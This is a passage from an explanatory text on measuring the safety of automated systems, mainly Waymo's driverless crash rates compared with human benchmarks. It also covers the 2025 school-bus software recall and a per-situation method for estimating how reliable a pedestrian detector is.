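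The change could reverse over a longer period. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software. During the trial, random assignment meant that they regularly read mammograms without it, which kept that skill in use. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, and radiologists there may eventually read every mammogram with a score beside it.

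## Records of deployed systems: driverless cars

Once a system is in everyday use, there is rarely a randomly chosen control group. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no human driver. Nobody assigns its trips at random to driverless cars or human drivers, so evaluators compare the fleet's crash rate with an estimate of how often people crash on similar roads. Estimating the human rate is harder than counting the fleet's crashes and miles.

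### From a count of crashes to a rate

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate λ per mile, the number of crashes in m miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λm:

Pr(k crashes) = exp(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

The estimated rate is k/m. The exact 95% interval for μ is constructed like the Clopper–Pearson interval, but with Poisson probabilities instead of binomial ones. Dividing both limits by m gives an interval for the rate. Dividing both limits instead by the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates.

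The counts in this table are inferred from the rates and percentage reductions that Waymo publishes. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026.

| | Serious injury or death | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crashes | 3 | 183 |
| 95% interval for μ | 0.6 to 8.8 | 157 to 212 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) |
| Crashes expected at the human rate | 58 | 1,024 |
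| Reduction | 95% (85–99%) | 82% (79–85%) |

Both columns cover the same miles, but the precision of each rate depends on the number of crashes. The rate in the first column could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times it, while the rate in the second is known to within about 16%.

These intervals treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's method allows for chance in both counts. Given the total number of crashes in the two groups, the number involving Waymo cars is binomial, so a Clopper–Pearson interval for Waymo's share can be converted into one for the ratio of the crash rates. The two methods give similar intervals because the human data cover billions of miles. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one. That reduction would have been statistically significant even if the human data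 had covered only 10 million miles.

Comparing minor crashes gives a clear result sooner than comparing deaths, because minor crashes are more frequent. Suppose a car really has 80% fewer crashes of some kind than human drivers. For an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the car's crash rate falls below the human rate, the test must be long enough that human drivers would be expected to have about 7.2 such crashes.

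| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1.9 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 4.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 34 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 660 million |

The last rate is the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and the others are Waymo's benchmarks for its own service areas. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly concluded that 6.1 million test miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences only in the less severe events.

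### Waymo's published comparisons

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with a human rate based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent than the human rate.

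The pattern was the same at 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For pedestrians the figures are 7 and 93, and for cyclists 9 and 65. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 compared with 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

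*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by the same group (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles to October 2023, against 2.80 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was based on only three crashes, so its 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 1.23. The present rate of 0.67 is higher but well inside that interval.

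In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The figure is the difference between the 1,024 expected crashes and the 183 observed, with one injured person assumed per crash. Calling it a minimum is too strong, because the expected number is an estimate that depends on how one counts human crashes.

### The choice of human benchmark

Waymo must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about every crash that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. Human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to compensate. If the police record 68% of these crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to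 about 696, the number avoided from 841 to about 513, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that its intervals do not include the uncertainty in this correction.

The paper applies no correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no suitable estimate. This works against Waymo if the police miss any of those crashes. However, a Waymo crash counts as serious only if a police report available by the time of publication confirms the injury. Waymo has only three confirmed crashes in this category, so three more would double its rate and cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

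Crash rates also depend on the kind of road. Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties it serves, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The injury crash rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the expected injury crashes, so an error in that city's benchmark would have a large effect on the total. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the benchmark is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

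Evaluators can also make the wrong comparison by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless fleet records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so its crash rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure instead of the second would make a driverless fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous relative to human drivers.

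The average for human drivers covers drunk drivers and people in old cars, so drivers of new vehicles are a tougher comparison. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made this comparison using claims from 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of the latest vehicles. Its injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. There is still no comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

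Professional drivers may be a better benchmark for a taxi service. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and with automated cars under human supervision. The supervised cars crashed about as often as the human drivers. Waymo had driven only about one million driverless miles in its pilot there, and the study's crash rates included minor collisions, so the comparison provides little evidence about serious injuries today.

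Part of the reduction could be because a Waymo car has no driver to be hurt, and sometimes no passenger either. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by the same 82%. This is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction.

Outside researchers dispute the size of the effect more than its direction. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls the human baseline the tricky part of the calculation, but accepts that the cars crash much less. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types, across every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. If intersection crashes fall proportionally more than other kinds, their share of all crashes falls too. In Waymo's data, that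 share is 39% for human drivers and 8% for Waymo. The paper finds that its approach and Waymo's give results in the same direction, although a mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes rose or fell.

The human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to erase the 82% reduction. None of the known problems would cause an error close to that size, so the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is strong. The evidence does not cover driving in snow, which is rare in the service areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to urban roads mapped in advance.

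### What the record shows on deaths

Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in their rate. It includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse, which contains three confirmed crashes, so at most three confirmed crashes were fatal.

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths. If Waymo's record included one death, the 95% interval for the expected number would be 0.03 to 5.6, which includes the human figure of about three. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

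The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but deaths may not have fallen as much if the remaining crashes were unusually violent. Waymo also cites a study in which its software drove through simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the simulator is. The study also included only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal fatal crashes that only a driverless car would have.

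### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed close to children getting off. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. By then Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

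Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

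Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, many with cameras mounted on its buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have had the correction. In another case, a student was still in the road when the car passed, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, asked whether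 the company would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, opened its own investigation on 23 January, when the Austin count had reached 23. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

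In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In the January incident, the car had waited as intended and the error came from the person advising it, which suggests one reason a sound correction could still not be enough.

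### Why the crash rate did not reveal the fault

When it announced the recall, Waymo also cited its record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This record is compatible with the recall because a crash rate measures one system-level property, "no crash with injury", and the cars violated another, "stay stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm". The violations led to no collisions, so they did not add to the crash count.

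Even a few injuries would have been hard to notice. The faulty release was in general use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles. At its average rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars illegally passed 50 buses in that time and one pass in a hundred injured a child, the expected number would rise from 11 to 11.5, a change far too small to detect.

Miles are also the wrong denominator for this fault. The relevant rate is

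illegal passes / encounters with a stopped school bus,

and most miles contain no such encounter. If the release made the cars drive on in one encounter out of a hundred, 299 independent encounters would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Test tracks or simulation could have provided them if the conditions that triggered it were present. Waymo's own monitoring did find the cause once the company looked at the rate of illegal passes instead of the rate of crashes. But the recall report gives no number of encounters, so outsiders cannot calculate the violation rate or compare it with that of human drivers.

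Other faults may be equally specific. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software again because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floods are rare in Waymo's service areas, and a good average rate on dry roads is little evidence of how the cars handle them.

### Past miles and new software

The August release also shows why miles driven on old software are uncertain evidence about new software. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles before that release, apparently without this fault. Waymo's total combines miles from many versions, so it reflects the fleet's average past behaviour, which may differ from that of the next release.

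Waymo defends this pooling. Dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, and researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems to measure the effect of automatic emergency braking. Recent miles also count most because the fleet is growing. Mileage figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* imply that about a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. These are good reasons to use the pooled rate to measure Waymo's effect on road safety so far. To approve a new release, Waymo relies on separate tests before deployment.

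A larger fleet makes it easier to evaluate each release separately. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo drives 34 million miles in nine or ten weeks, which is enough to show an 80% reduction in serious injuries. A release replaced sooner cannot provide that evidence alone, and the result would come only after the public had taken the risk.

Evaluators can instead carry over some of the old evidence by giving it a weight w between 0 and 1. If the old version had k₀ crashes in m₀ miles and the new one has k₁ in m₁, the combined rate is

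(k₁ + wk₀) / (m₁ + wm₀).

Suppose the old version had 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles and the new one has had five in its first 5 million. If the old version's data are given weight w, the estimated rate for the new version is 1.00 per million miles with w = 0, 0.78 with w = 0.1 and 0.69 with w = 1. All three are far below the human rate of 3.77, so the choice of w hardly affects that comparison, but it greatly affects whether the new version appears worse than the old one. If the crash rate had not changed, five or more crashes in 5 million miles would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the new data alone do not establish whether the new version is worse.

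The case for a weight above zero is that an update usually leaves most of the system unchanged, including the brakes, the sensors and much of the code. A team that has produced a series of safe releases has also probably produced another. Engineers can replay recorded drives through both versions and look for scenes where the new one behaves differently. Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious way to use such reasons.

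The school-bus fault is a strong argument against setting w close to 1 merely because a feature has not changed. The feature that made way for priority vehicles was old and had caused no known problem of this kind, but it failed when Waymo changed the predictions it used. An engineer who relied on the feature's good record would have been wrong about the situation in which it failed. The weight should therefore depend on the situation, and be at or near zero where the update could change the car's behaviour.

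### Evidence sorted by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for keeping evidence from different situations separate when learned components run in "shadow mode". In this mode, a component receives real inputs during a drive but does not control the vehicle, so developers can record its successes and failures without risk to anyone.

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the operating conditions into situations by combining properties such as weather and time of day. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight.
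2. For each situation, count the component's successes, r, and failures, s. If the situation is uncertain, divide the result. A failure that had an 80% chance of happening in rain adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.
3. Estimate the success probability in each situation as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and its uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2).
4. Average the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

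With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Both formulas come from subjective logic, a calculus for tracking how much evidence supports each probability.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a YOLOv12 object detector, using 10,000 labelled road images. Each person in an image counted as one trial, which succeeded if the detector found them.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success probability | Uncertainty |
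|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog does not show in the pooled figure. Averaging over situations gives the same overall estimate, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about rarely observed situations. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more testing. The data already suggest a real weakness, since the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 5 out of 22 is 8% to 45%, well below the pooled figure. That interval assumes 22 independent trials, but several of the people may have been in the same picture.

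Herd and colleagues keep the components separate because they consider a single statistical model of the whole system infeasible in most cases. They argue that engineers could hardly build or maintain a model that includes every relevant dependence between components, and that industry neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Their claim that such a model is infeasible is plausible for a car in city traffic, but they do not test it. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft shows that such a model is possible for a small system with strong simplifications. The claim also does not apply to a crash rate, which requires no model of how the components interact.

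Separate estimates for each component do not give a failure rate for the whole car, and Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work. They also point out that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden, although both count as one failure. A detector's record would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because that fault came from predicting what the bus would do.

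The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no property. Ten properties make 1,024 situations, and the 24,650 people in the test images would provide an average of only 24 trials for each. Someone also has to think of the right properties. If nobody lists "stopped school bus", failures in that situation are hidden in a larger category such as "clear, daytime".

The experiment used stored images that were already labelled. A real drive in shadow mode has no labels, so developers would need another sensor or a human reviewer to find out which people the detector missed.

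CUBICS cannot discount old evidence, and Herd and colleagues recognise that this leads to overconfidence when a component's performance changes. If developers retrained the detector and its success rate in clear daytime conditions fell from 65% to 40%, the combined estimate after 500 new trials would still be 62%, because the 4,242 old trials outweigh the new ones. The new trials alone would give 40%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.
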